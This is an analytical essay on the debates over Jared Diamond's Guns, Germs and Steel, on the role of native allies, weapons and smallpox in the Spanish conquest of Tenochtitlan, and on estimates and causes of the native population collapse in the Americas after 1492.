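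Huntington later led the American Eugenics Society, and other writers used similar claims to present colonial rule as natural. If heat made people lazy, a colonial government could blame their poverty on the climate and justify forcing them to work. The theory was also bad at explaining why peoples in similar climates lived in very different ways, and why the same place could be powerful in one century and weak in another while its climate hardly changed.

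Many geographers turned to possibilism, which the French historian Lucien Febvre named in the 1920s when he defended the work of the geographer Paul Vidal de la Blache. Possibilists held that an environment offers a range of options, and that people choose among them according to their skills, habits and aims. This avoided the worst errors of determinism but explained rather little. If a river valley permits both rice farming and cattle herding, for example, possibilism does not explain why nearly everyone there grows rice.

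Judkins, Smith and Keys (2008), in The Geographical Journal, treat determinism as a matter of degree, which is more useful than just deciding whether Diamond is a determinist. An environment can make an outcome certain, make it more likely, or only rule out some alternatives. Diamond usually argues that it makes outcomes more likely, though over thousands of years and whole continents he comes close to saying it makes them certain. He also differs from Huntington about how the environment works. In his account it affects food, disease and contact between societies, and he insists that people everywhere are equally intelligent. The historian J. R. McNeill (2001), in *The World According to Jared Diamond*, still calls the book geographical determinism, though "the best entry in that category I have ever seen".

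### Blaut on selective examples

Some objections to Diamond's theory would make it false if they are right, while others concern how people use it and might hold even if he had every fact right. Blaut combined the two. He argued that environmental determinism had for centuries supported a Eurocentric history, in which progress naturally leads to Europe, and that Diamond had revived it with the prestige of natural science. A theory can be convenient for Europeans and still be true, so this charge depends on Blaut's factual objections.

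One of the best objections to Diamond's argument concerns the dates of early farming. Archaeologists have worked far more in Southwest Asia than in New Guinea, and plant remains survive better in dry ground than in the wet tropics. The Fertile Crescent may therefore look earliest partly because people have searched there most. This makes Diamond's ranking of regions uncertain, although it doesn't show that farming began first in any tropical region.

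Later research has also counted against some of Blaut's alternatives. He suggested that people might first have domesticated rice in India or Southeast Asia, but most archaeologists now place the earliest rice farming in China's Yangtze valley. He also doubted Diamond's account of farmers spreading from China through Taiwan to the islands, but later work on languages and ancient DNA supports an expansion from Taiwan.

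Blaut also accused Diamond of finding barriers wherever he needed them. His clearest example is Australia, where people did not take up farming although New Guineans practised it just across the Torres Strait, a narrow sea with islands along the way. Diamond attributes this to isolation. Blaut replies that Aboriginal Australians probably chose not to farm because they managed well without it. The islanders traded with people on the Australian side, and some kept gardens, so those people probably knew something about farming. But northern Australia's soils are mostly poor and its rainfall is very seasonal, so the environment may have led them to decide that farming wasn't worth the effort.

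The Cape of Good Hope is a better case for Diamond. He argues that Xhosa farmers, whose crops needed summer rain, stopped where winter rainfall began, and that wheat could not reach the Cape through the African tropics. Blaut says most of the land held by the Khoi, the local herders, was too dry for crops, and that they sensibly kept to their animals. Yet Dutch settlers were growing wheat near the Cape within a few years of landing in 1652. Some good wheat land had therefore been there all along, though Blaut points out that there was little of it.

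### Culture and choice

The historian William McNeill, J. R. McNeill's father, reviewed Diamond's book in The New York Review of Books in 1997 and thought it underrated culture. *Guns, Germs and Steel and beyond* (2026), a page of links and extracts, includes parts of the exchange that followed. Diamond granted that understanding the Second World War requires studying the cultures of Germany, France and their neighbours. But he wrote that to explain why Eurasian societies destroyed Native American ones, one has to study the environments in which cultures operated. McNeill answered that humans change their surroundings more than any other species, and often escape a limit by inventing something.

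Farmers eventually grew maize from Peru to Canada, but how long this took matters to Diamond. J. R. McNeill accepts that the plant's need to adapt to new day lengths slowed its spread north from Mexico. A delay of some thousands of years is enough to support Diamond's argument, because he is asking what each society had when the ships arrived.

J. R. McNeill has a stronger example in cattle, which became fundamental in India and important in Europe but mattered little in China. He says that China's environment suited cattle well enough but its society and economy did not. Diamond usually replies that such differences even out on a large scale. He compares his method to predicting births at a Los Angeles hospital, where he can say that between 480 and 520 of the next 1,000 babies will be boys but cannot predict the sex of any one child. The analogy makes his theory look stronger than it is,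 because the hospital prediction works only with many separate births, and there are only a handful of continents. One unusual choice by one large state might not average out.

McNeill also doubts that Eurasia's lead needs much explaining. About 80 percent of all people over the past 3,000 years have lived there, so it would probably have produced the most powerful societies even if power were distributed at random. Diamond disputed this on a panel with him in 2000. I think Diamond had the better argument in one respect, because Eurasia has well under half the world's land, so its share of the population needs explaining too. Productive crops and animals are an obvious part of the explanation.

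Errington and Gewertz accept that guns, germs and steel made European conquests possible, but they say Diamond treats them as sufficient, as though anyone with the power to dominate others will use it. They cite the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who found that only about 6 percent of societies are almost continually at war. In their view, the search for profit under mercantilism and capitalism gave Europeans particular reasons to cross oceans and seize land, and Diamond wrongly treats those economic systems as minor, late causes.

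Timothy Burke, a historian of Africa, partly agrees with them. In *Diamond, Cultural Anthropology, Postcolonial Theory* (2005), he too says that Diamond misses how much the cultural meaning of goods affects what people do with them.

Diamond's theory is compatible with most of this, because it doesn't require every powerful society to be aggressive. If several societies can cross an ocean with superior weapons, one of them will probably use those weapons sooner or later. Kelly's figure does not settle the matter, since a society that is usually at peace can still conquer a weaker neighbour. But this defence leaves much about particular conquests unexplained, including why one conqueror wanted silver and forced labour when others wanted trade.

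### Why western Europe and not China

J. R. McNeill considers it harder to explain why western Europeans, and not the Chinese, did most of the overseas conquering, and he thinks the book fails here.

Diamond answers that Europe's mountains and peninsulas kept it divided, while China's smoother geography helped it unite. In a divided continent, no single ruler could stop an innovation everywhere. Columbus found a royal sponsor in Spain after several refusals. But when China's court ended Admiral Zheng He's voyages in 1433, China had no rival court to send another fleet.

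Blaut objects that much of the relevant growth took place in northern and western Europe, a large part of which is open plain, and that few modern borders there follow natural barriers. He also denies that China stagnated after the Middle Ages, and says its technology and living standards matched Europe's until the later eighteenth century. McNeill points to places where division brought no such benefit. India was divided for most of its recorded history and outsiders repeatedly invaded it, and Europe itself was divided in the eighth century but posed no threat to anyone across an ocean.

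*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested the first half of Diamond's answer with a computer model. The model divided the map into small cells, gave each one its terrain and farmland, and let simulated states fight their neighbours. Rugged terrain alone produced one large state in China and many in Europe. But even without rugged terrain, the same pattern emerged from differences in where the most productive farmland lay, especially the rich core of northern China. Geography may well have encouraged China's unity, but not necessarily through the mountains and coastlines that Diamond emphasises.

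The model does not establish whether division caused expansion. That depends on further claims, such as that constant warfare gave European states better armies and ships. McNeill says it is "logically impossible" to explain a temporary lead by permanent conditions. He gives the example of Egypt, whose power rose and fell over thousands of years while the Nile flooded in much the same way. He is right that permanent conditions alone cannot explain a temporary lead, but they can help explain one in combination with something new. Spain's Atlantic coast became far more valuable once ships could reach the Americas and return. Such an explanation must include ships, money and political decisions as well as the coastline, which is close to what McNeill himself recommends.

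### Whether an explanation excuses conquest

In 2003 the geography journal Antipode published several critical reviews of Diamond's book together with his reply. Andrew Sluyter called the book "junk science" and argued that its new determinism had not broken enough with the version that served empires. Paul Robbins was kinder about the evidence but thought Diamond had used it to support a dead theory. Diamond wrote that he did not understand the criticisms and found their quality disappointing.

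David Correia (2013), in *F**k Jared Diamond*, makes the political charge most bluntly. He says that Diamond treats colonial violence as a product of nature, and quotes Diamond's remark that the different histories of Africa and Europe come ultimately from "differences in real estate". He argues that readers who benefit from inequality like the theory because it blames nobody. Errington and Gewertz suspect the same of the comfortable Americans whose colleges assigned the book. They also object to its cover, which reproduces John Everett Millais's painting of Pizarro seizing Atahualpa. They think Millais condemned the conquest and that the cover turns his painting into a neutral summary of world history.

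Diamond anticipated the charge in his introduction. He wrote that people often confuse explaining something with justifying it, but that psychologists study murderers to prevent murder and doctors study diseases to prevent disease. The distinction is logically sound. Differences between continents can make a conquest very likely while each person who takes part remains responsible for what he does. If Pizarro had stayed in Panama, another European would probably have invaded Peru within a few decades, but Pizarro still chose to have Atahualpa killed after taking the ransom. Errington and Gewertz insist that the capacity for brutality does not absolve those who use it, and Diamond's theory does not contradict them.

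Diamond's critics have little evidence about whether readers draw the wrong lesson anyway. Errington and Gewertz describe what students and a college president told them, and admit that their account of the book's appeal is speculation. Commenting on Savage Minds' *Diamond’s Argument about the Haves and Have-Nots* (2005), Burke objected that they had guessed at readers' motives without asking the readers, and that a bad reason for liking a book does not make it wrong.

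The critics have a better case about what Diamond leaves out of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, above all slavery and colonial labour laws. The Appendix's *Anthropology, Footnoted*, an anthropologist's review of one of his later books, defends him against the broader complaint that he ignores human agency, noting that he wrote about leaders' decisions in *Collapse*. That is a fair defence of his work as a whole, but *Guns, Germs, and Steel* still leaves those subjects out.

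J. R. McNeill pointed out a political implication that does depend on whether the theory is true. Diamond writes that the course of history as of 8000 BC still "lies heavily on us". McNeill took this to mean that about a fifth of humanity, mostly in Africa, the Americas and the Pacific, will stay behind for the foreseeable future whatever policies their governments adopt. If so, much of the World Bank's development lending would be based on a mistake. But this claim can be tested, and the economists' finding that many of the colonised societies that were richer in 1500 are now among the poorer ones counts against such a lasting advantage.

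## Allies, weapons and smallpox at Tenochtitlan

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities in the Valley of Mexico, Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, which took tribute from hundreds of smaller states. Tenochtitlan, the most powerful, stood on an island in a shallow lake, and its people called themselves the Mexica. They usually let a defeated ruler stay in office as long as he paid tribute. The empire therefore contained many governments with their own soldiers and little reason to be loyal to the capital. Tlaxcala, a confederation to the east, had never submitted, and by 1519 Aztec territory surrounded it.

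Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba that February with about 450 men. The island's governor, Diego Velázquez, had authorised him only to explore, but Cortés also founded a settlement and marched inland. He allied with the Totonacs on the Gulf coast, left a third of his men there, and set out for Tenochtitlan in August with about 300 Spaniards (Hassig 2016, *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*).

In September Cortés reached Tlaxcala, whose army fought him repeatedly over the next three weeks. He lost more than 45 men and nearly ran out of food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the whole force if they had kept fighting, and that they proposed the alliance, which Cortés later reported as his own victory. They were losing a long war against the Aztecs, in which both sides had similar weapons and neither could easily break the other's lines. Spanish crossbows, guns and small cannon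 could open a gap, but 300 Spaniards were too few to exploit it without Tlaxcalan soldiers.

*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) gives more weight to the Tlaxcalans' fear. Cortés wrote to the king that he had burned more than ten villages, and that the Tlaxcalans made peace to save their homes and families. Both motives probably mattered, and the Tlaxcalans disagreed among themselves. According to Hassig, their general Xicotencatl ignored four orders to stop fighting and gave way only after some of his troops withdrew.

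### The flight from the city and the siege

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 with his Spaniards and a few thousand Tlaxcalans. He later claimed that he arrested the emperor Montezuma within a week and ruled through him for months. Hassig accepts this, but Townsend, drawing on the historian Francis Brooks, dates the arrest to about April 1520. A few hundred men who depended on the city for food could hardly have held its ruler for months without a revolt. Cortés also had a legal reason to lie. The king of Spain could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so if Montezuma had surrendered early, all later resistance would count as rebellion.

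In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a larger force that Velázquez had sent to arrest Cortés. Cortés went to the coast, defeated Narváez largely through bribery, and recruited his men. While he was away, Cortés's deputy in Tenochtitlan, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred unarmed Mexica at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés came back in June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans and was trapped. On the night of 30 June he fled along a causeway. Hassig puts the Spanish losses at more than 860. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans were lost. Montezuma had also died by then, killed by the Spaniards according to Hassig.

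The survivors had nowhere to go but Tlaxcala. Xicotencatl wanted to end the alliance, but Maxixcatzin, one of Tlaxcala's rulers, argued for keeping it and won.

Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlan by the autumn. It killed Cuitlahuac, the new emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, about eighty days into his reign. Brooks argued that the epidemic was mild, much like an outbreak in Europe. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest of Mexico*, checked that claim against a wide range of sources in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He concluded that the disease was several times as deadly as in Europe but probably killed less than half the population. Hassig puts the toll at about 40 percent within a year. These are all estimates, because nobody counted the dead, but several independent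 sources record that Cuitlahuac and other rulers died of smallpox.

Cortés spent the autumn attacking Aztec allies near Tlaxcala. Ten more ships reached the coast between mid-1520 and early 1521, bringing men, horses and gunpowder. At the end of December, Cortés marched back to the Valley of Mexico with Ixtlilxochitl, a claimant to the throne of Tetzcoco. Tetzcoco's ruler fled, which gave the invaders a base in the empire's second city. There they assembled thirteen brigantines, small warships with oars and sails, using timber that porters had carried from Tlaxcala.

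The siege began in late May 1521. Three columns attacked along the causeways while the brigantines protected their flanks and intercepted canoes bringing food and water to the city. Cuauhtemoc, the last emperor, surrendered on 13 August.

### How many of the besiegers were Spanish

Hassig puts about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies in each of the three columns. The 600 Spaniards were therefore between 0.8 and 1 percent of an army of roughly 61,000 to 76,000. These figures leave out the men on the brigantines. At a muster in April, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. Using that total of 904 raises the Spanish share to between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. Other estimates of the allied force run from 50,000 to 200,000, so the share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Cortés had good reason to know how many Spaniards he had, but the allied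 totals are round numbers that nobody can now check.

*The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) says that less than 1 percent of the attackers were Spanish and that most were Aztec subjects. So the siege was in large part a revolt within the empire.

### A war among Mexican states

Historians have used such facts to build a different account of the conquest. Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that small bands of Spaniards did not overpower American empires on their own. They needed large numbers of native allies, who hoped to use the Spaniards in local struggles, according to a summary of his conclusion in Shepherd Express' *Montezuma's Restless Ghost*. His later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* goes further. It portrays Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among indigenous peoples,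 according to HistoryNet, and Montezuma as a shrewd strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule, according to Kirkus Reviews. Townsend's *Fifth Sun* (2019) tells the story from histories that Nahuatl speakers wrote, which earlier historians had often dismissed as unreliable, according to the history magazine Not Even Past.

The aims of Cortés's native allies explain several events that look odd if he was directing everything. On the way to Tenochtitlan in 1519, his men massacred the nobles of Cholula, which had recently switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. Cortés said he had uncovered a plot, but Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the massacre to test Cortés's loyalty and bring Cholula back to their side. Another ally, Ixtlilxochitl, wanted his family's throne. Hassig also doubts that Cortés commanded the large armies of 1521, since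 native leaders supplied nearly all the soldiers.

That last claim seems too strong. Before the assault, Xicotencatl left for home, perhaps only because the planting season had come, and Cortés had him hanged as a deserter. A junior partner could not normally execute the general of the state he most depended on. Hassig reads the hanging as a warning to other allies who were thinking of leaving.

The allies' numbers also don't explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge. After the siege, the Spaniards numbered about a thousand in a country of millions, and the Oxford University Press essay describes Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala as the states best placed to take over the region. But the allied states were rivals who had united only against Tenochtitlan, smallpox had killed many of their leaders, and Cortés was already choosing successors. More Spaniards also kept arriving. Even so, campaigns in and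 around the former empire went on for another 26 years, again with mostly native armies. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* extends the conquest of what is now Mexico to the end of the century.

According to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, Tlaxcala kept its own government under the Spanish crown and later asked to be excused from tribute because of its military help. Although it had defeated its old enemy, it now had to petition a king overseas.

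### Whether the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods

In a popular version of the story, the Mexica hardly resisted at first because they took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east. The American Historical Association's page still says they thought the strangers might be returning gods.

Townsend finds little evidence for this. Cortés never claimed it in his letters, the main eyewitness account from the time. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to Mexico, was one of the first to put it in print, in 1552. The full Quetzalcoatl story appears only in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants. The assistants were young men from noble families, and Townsend suggests that a prophecy helped them explain why their elders had been caught unprepared. Her account of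 their motives is a guess, but it is well established that the story appeared late.

People called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a dangerous spirit, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled that Cortés once sent out a lame, one-eyed old musketeer to pose as a *teotl*. That choice makes more sense if the word suggested a frightening sorcerer.

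The Mexica also behaved as if they were facing men. Montezuma had painters record the number of soldiers, horses and ships. His people later made extra-long spears to use against riders, and when they captured a cannon they could not fire, they sank it in the lake.

### What would have happened without each cause

Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, proposes testing a supposed cause by imagining one event changed as little as possible and asking whether the outcome would still have happened. The answer is always conjecture, but the sources support some conjectures much better than others.

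The Spaniards would probably have failed without allies. They were close to defeat when Tlaxcala made peace in 1519, and in July 1520 it gave them food and shelter when they had lost their cannon and every survivor was wounded. On 30 June 1521, during the siege, the Mexica lured Cortés across a gap in a causeway, captured 68 Spaniards and sacrificed them. Most of the allies went home, and for four days the Spaniards could only defend their camps. The attack recovered once the allies returned. Hassig thinks they came back because the Spaniards had held out, while Townsend points out that Cortés reports a new shipment of powder and crossbows just before he mentions their return.

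Hassig's two articles differ on how much guns mattered. In 2001 he judged them inessential, because the Spaniards lost all their cannon in 1520 and nearly ran out of powder in the last weeks of the siege, yet still won. In 2016 he wrote that Aztec armies remained superior wherever gunpowder weapons did not disrupt their formations. The 2001 argument is weak because ships had brought replacements for the lost cannon before the siege, and the defenders were starving by the time powder ran short.

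Taking away all the Spanish weapons, including steel, crossbows and horses, would be a much bigger change. Townsend considers the Spaniards nearly invincible on open ground, where a few riders could break up a crowd of foot soldiers and metal armour stopped most arrows. The alliance with Tlaxcala probably depended on these advantages, because the Spaniards would have had little to offer without them. This is an inference about the Tlaxcalans' reasoning, since no Tlaxcalan record of the decision survives from 1519.

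The brigantines mattered mainly because Cortés was short of time. Spanish ships avoided the Gulf during the hurricane season, so he could expect no more powder until the winter. Hassig believes a few more weeks of fighting would almost certainly have turned the war against Cortés. Without the brigantines, more food would have reached the city, and the defenders' canoes could have attacked the causeways freely. The siege might well have failed that summer, though Cortés's allies also had canoes and might have kept up a looser blockade.

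Smallpox is the hardest cause to judge. It killed leaders on both sides, including Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala and the Aztec emperor Cuitlahuac, so Townsend doubts that it decided the war. But the deaths affected the two sides differently. A new Aztec emperor normally secured the loyalty of subject states by leading a campaign against some of them, and large armies could gather only after the harvest, from early December. Cuitlahuac died at almost exactly that time of year. Tlaxcala had already committed itself when Maxixcatzin died, and few Spaniards were at risk because most had probably had smallpox as children. A healthy Cuitlahuac might have kept more cities loyal, but the sources don't show how they would have responded.

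### Whether Mexico could have escaped conquest

The war could have gone differently at many points. Velázquez tried to remove Cortés from command before the expedition sailed, but arrived at the harbour just too late. Some of Cortés's men plotted to return to Cuba. In the ambush of 30 June 1521, four Mexica were dragging Cortés away when the soldier Cristóbal de Olea killed them and died himself. Hassig argues that if Olea had failed, the Spaniards would probably have split into factions and withdrawn to the coast.

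But Hassig also writes that it would have made little difference if the conquest had come a few years earlier or later, and Townsend calls it inevitable that Cortés or "some other soon-to-follow expedition" would succeed. These claims are consistent, because a single rescue could decide whether Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 without deciding whether Spain eventually conquered central Mexico. Expeditions left Cuba for this coast in 1517, 1518 and 1519, and Narváez followed in 1520. Aztec treasure was on display in Brussels before the siege began.

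Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. If each expedition had only a one in three chance of success, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent. The one in three is invented, and the attempts would not have been independent, because each new epidemic could have weakened the Aztecs further, while a victory would have given them time to learn. The historian Hugh Thomas suggested that with better luck Cuauhtemoc's people might have modernised as Japan did in the nineteenth century. Townsend finds that unbelievable, given how far they were from making steel or gunpowder.

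She supports her view with other European victories against large numbers. But one of her examples, Hernando de Soto's expedition through what is now the southeastern United States, won battles and founded no colony. In southern Chile the Mapuche adopted the horse, drove the Spaniards out of most of their territory around 1600 and kept it for more than two centuries. They had no capital to seize and no tribute system to take over. The Aztecs had both, along with subjects willing to help an invader, so later expeditions would have had better prospects in Mexico than in Chile.

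## Population collapse in the Americas

After 1492 the native population fell in almost every part of the Americas that Europeans entered. In several regions it fell by nine-tenths or more, usually over a century or longer. Almost all scholars agree that Old World diseases caused much of the loss, but they disagree about why the diseases were so deadly and how much of the loss came from the way Europeans treated the survivors.

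### Childhood exposure and inherited resistance

The historian Alfred Crosby set out the biological explanation in 1976. A virgin-soil epidemic strikes people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore, Crosby wrote, "immunologically almost defenseless". Smallpox and measles are the main examples. Anyone who survives measles is immune for life, so the virus needs a steady supply of new children and dies out where fewer than a few hundred thousand people are in regular contact. Epidemiologists call such infections crowd diseases.

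In sixteenth-century Europe, most people caught these diseases as small children. That was often the safest age, because many viral infections are milder in childhood, babies have some antibodies from their mothers, and parents who had already survived the disease could care for them. When smallpox first reached an American village, the adults had no more protection than the children. Everyone could fall ill within a few weeks, leaving nobody to fetch water or plant the maize.

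Diamond argues that Eurasians also had genetic resistance, because epidemics had been killing the most susceptible among them for many generations. He wrote that Native Americans had "neither immune nor genetic resistance". David Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, criticizes historians for blurring the two when they write that Native Americans had "no immunity". People who survive smallpox gain antibodies, which they cannot pass on except as temporary protection for infants, but they can pass on genes that make an infection milder. If Native Americans lacked only childhood exposure, their disadvantage should have shrunk once children grew up with the disease, whereas a genetic disadvantage would have lasted much longer.

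Iceland helps separate these explanations because its people were European but too few to keep smallpox circulating. When the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 Icelanders, by Jones's figures. Other estimates put the loss at 20 to 25 percent. Even by the lower estimates, an epidemic could devastate a population that had no special genetic weakness.

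The evidence for an inherited difference is much thinner. Diamond cites a study in India in which children with type A blood were seven times as likely to catch smallpox as other children. But nearly all Native Americans have type O blood, so any such effect should have helped them. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, and Jones doubts that strong resistance could have evolved by 1500. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated Amazonian peoples had normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines. He suggested instead that Native Americans were unusually similar to one another genetically, so a virus adapted to one person would do more harm to the next. That is plausible, but nobody can test it on the people of 1520, and Jones concludes that the genetic contribution is probably unknowable.

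Bad conditions could make the same diseases far deadlier for people of Old World descent too. Nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers who caught smallpox in the American Civil War died of it. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, and infection worsens malnutrition because a sick person needs more food but has less appetite. Colonial rule caused some of the hunger in the Americas, but skeletons show that many people in Mexico and the Andes were malnourished before Europeans arrived.

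### How many people there were

Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492. In 1939 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated it at 8.4 million, and in 1966 Henry Dobyns estimated it at about 112 million. Researchers work from tribute lists, reports of army sizes, the remains of houses, or the amount of food the land could supply, and each method requires assumptions. To use a tribute list, for example, they have to guess how many people lived in a household and how many households paid nothing. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook used such lists to estimate that central Mexico had 25.3 million people in 1519. Rudolph Zambardino allowed for the uncertainties in their method and got a range of 2.2 to 28 million.

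Dobyns estimated the population before contact by working backwards from later, better records and assuming that more than 95 percent of the people had died. His total therefore isn't evidence that 95 percent died.

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, tried to use all the published estimates of the population before European arrival. They collected 119 estimates for seven regions and added up the regional figures in every possible combination. The median total was 60.5 million, and the middle half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They found too few regional figures to do the same for 1600, so they used six million, the median of earlier estimates for both continents. That gives a fall of 90 percent, or 54.5 million people.

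Koch and colleagues' range for the population decline, 87 to 92 percent, understates the uncertainty. It reflects only uncertainty about the population in 1492, because they held the later population fixed at about six million. Published estimates for 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. If the Americas had 44.8 million people in 1492 and 10 million in 1600, the decline was 78 percent. Koch and colleagues also gave every estimate equal weight, although many of them depend on the same few documents.

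The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, in *La catastrofe non era un destino* (2005), suggested a lower starting population of perhaps 30 or 40 million, with fewer than ten million left by the early seventeenth century, a loss of at least two-thirds. Robert Jackson (2024) objects that the conventional figure of a 90 percent loss is calculated from estimates with little concrete evidence behind them. I would treat a loss of more than half as secure and 90 percent as a reasonable central estimate that could be far off.

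The estimate of the population in 1492 also affects which explanation of its decline seems plausible. Livi-Bacci points out that the higher the estimate, the more the decline seems due to epidemics alone, since a few thousand Spaniards could hardly have worked tens of millions of people to death. If the population was smaller, forced labour and hunger could explain more of the loss.

### Hispaniola before smallpox

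The first Spanish colony was on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Estimates of how many Taíno lived there in 1492 run from 60,000 to 8 million. The friar Bartolomé de Las Casas reported 4 million, but most modern estimates put the whole Caribbean at 300,000 to 500,000. A 1508 census found about 60,000 people on the island. Koch and colleagues call this an 85 percent fall from Las Casas's figure, but the fall from 4 million would be 98.5 percent. An 85 percent fall fits a starting population of 400,000.

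Most historians agree that smallpox did not reach Hispaniola until 1518. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) stresses that the Taíno were close to extinction by then. It attributes their decline to the confiscation of their labour, overwork, and the breakup of their communities, which also kept them from having children.

In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003), Livi-Bacci used a simple model to show how a few Europeans could starve a much larger population. He supposed that 150,000 Taíno were left in 1502, when a new governor brought the number of Europeans to about 3,000. Each European consumed three times as much as a Taíno, and Taíno farmers grew no surplus, so feeding the Europeans took the work of 9,000 farmers. Another 12,000 people, a third of the adult men, dug for gold instead of growing food. He calculated that these demands took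 35.9 percent of the food on which the rest of the population lived.

His percentage seems too high, because he counts both the food the Europeans ate and the food eaten by the farmers who grew it as a loss to everyone else. A simpler count starts with the 138,000 people who were not in the mines, each producing enough for one person. The Europeans took 9,000 of those shares, which left 129,000 for 150,000 Taíno, a shortage of 14 percent. In an economy without a surplus, that still means hunger every year. If the island had 1.5 million people, the same demands would have caused a shortage of little more than 1 percent.

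Livi-Bacci offers the model only as an illustration, but documents from the island describe a population failing to replace itself. One appeal to the crown, in a collection from the National Humanities Center, warned of a "daily decline in numbers" and predicted that the Indians would die out unless policy changed. It also relayed the settlers' request for enslaved Africans to make up for the shortage of Indian labour. In 1514 officials allotted 26,189 Indians to Spanish masters, and only 6.1 percent of them were children, according to The Dream Variation's *Child Population of Indians in Hispaniola (c.1514)* (2025), a blog post based on the historian Luis Arranz Márquez's figures. Children made up a third or more of most pre-industrial populations. The officials were distributing workers and probably missed many children, but it is hard to explain so low a figure by undercounting alone.

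However, diseases other than smallpox could also have crossed the ocean. According to Noble David Cook's *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, about 1,500 Europeans arrived with Columbus's second fleet in 1493, and many people on the island soon fell ill. The medical historian Francisco Guerra identifies the illness as influenza in *The Earliest American Epidemic*, a diagnosis that depends on old descriptions of symptoms. Influenza could explain heavy losses in the first years, but it does not easily explain why the population kept falling for another 25 years. Hispaniola therefore shows that a population could collapse without smallpox, but not that it could collapse without any new disease.

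### The epidemic of 1545

Forced labour and confiscated food explain the losses in Mexico less well. Livi-Bacci applied his model to 1570, when New Spain had about 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million native people. Even if Mexican farmers had grown no surplus, the newcomers' demands would have taken less than 4 percent of everyone else's food. He accepts that the losses there need other explanations, such as epidemics.

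A disease other than smallpox may have caused the worst of these epidemics. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, attribute 5 to 8 million deaths to the smallpox of 1519–20, and another 7 to 17 million to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. These totals are based on the assumption that Mexico had a large population before the conquest. Nahuatl speakers called the later disease *cocoliztli*, meaning "pest", a name too general to identify it.

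The best physical evidence comes from teeth in a Mexican cemetery that historical documents link to the 1545 epidemic. *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* reports that Åshild Vågene and colleagues recovered DNA of the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* from the teeth. The strain was Paratyphi C, which causes paratyphoid, a fever similar to typhoid that spreads through contaminated food and water.

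Europeans probably brought Paratyphi C to the Americas. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* mentions it in a thirteenth-century skeleton from Norway, so it was in Europe before Columbus sailed. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* reports the same lineage in a man from the Spanish army. This shows that the strain was on both sides of the Atlantic, but he lived too late for the find to show which way it had crossed.

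Finding *Salmonella* in people who died during an epidemic does not prove that it killed most of the others who died. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, published three years after the *Salmonella* discovery, still described the cause of New Spain's deadliest epidemics as unknown. Acuna-Soto and colleagues had proposed a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, carried by rodents and made worse by a severe drought recorded in tree rings. Most viruses that cause such fevers store their genes as RNA, as do the measles and influenza viruses. RNA rarely survives for centuries, and a search for DNA would miss all of these viruses.

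If the disease was native to Mexico, the Spaniards' immunity from childhood does not explain well who died, and drought and hunger become more important explanations. Paratyphoid would also have spread more easily where people were crowded or short of clean water. The epidemics killed Indigenous people at the highest rate, followed by Africans and then Europeans. Africans and Europeans both came from the Old World, so the gap between them may have owed more to slavery than to immunity, though they had also grown up among different diseases.

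DNA evidence has also weakened the old idea that the Americas were almost free of disease before 1492. In 2025 researchers reported a leprosy bacterium in the remains of people who lived in what are now Canada and Argentina about a thousand years ago. Leprosy is not a crowd disease like smallpox, and the finding does not change the case for virgin-soil epidemics of smallpox or measles.

### Why numbers did not recover

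A population that loses a third of its people in an epidemic can recover within a few generations. To explain a loss of 90 percent, Koch and colleagues point out that at least eight major diseases reached the Americas. If each killed 30 percent of those still alive, about 6 percent would remain, but this calculation leaves out births between epidemics.

Suppose instead that an epidemic kills 30 percent of the population every 15 years, and that the survivors' numbers grow at a steady yearly rate g until the next one. After six cycles, or 90 years, the share of the original population that remains is:

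(0.7 × (1 + g)¹⁵)⁶

| Yearly growth between epidemics | Share remaining after 90 years |
|---|---|
| −0.5% | 7% |
| 0% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 2% | 70% |

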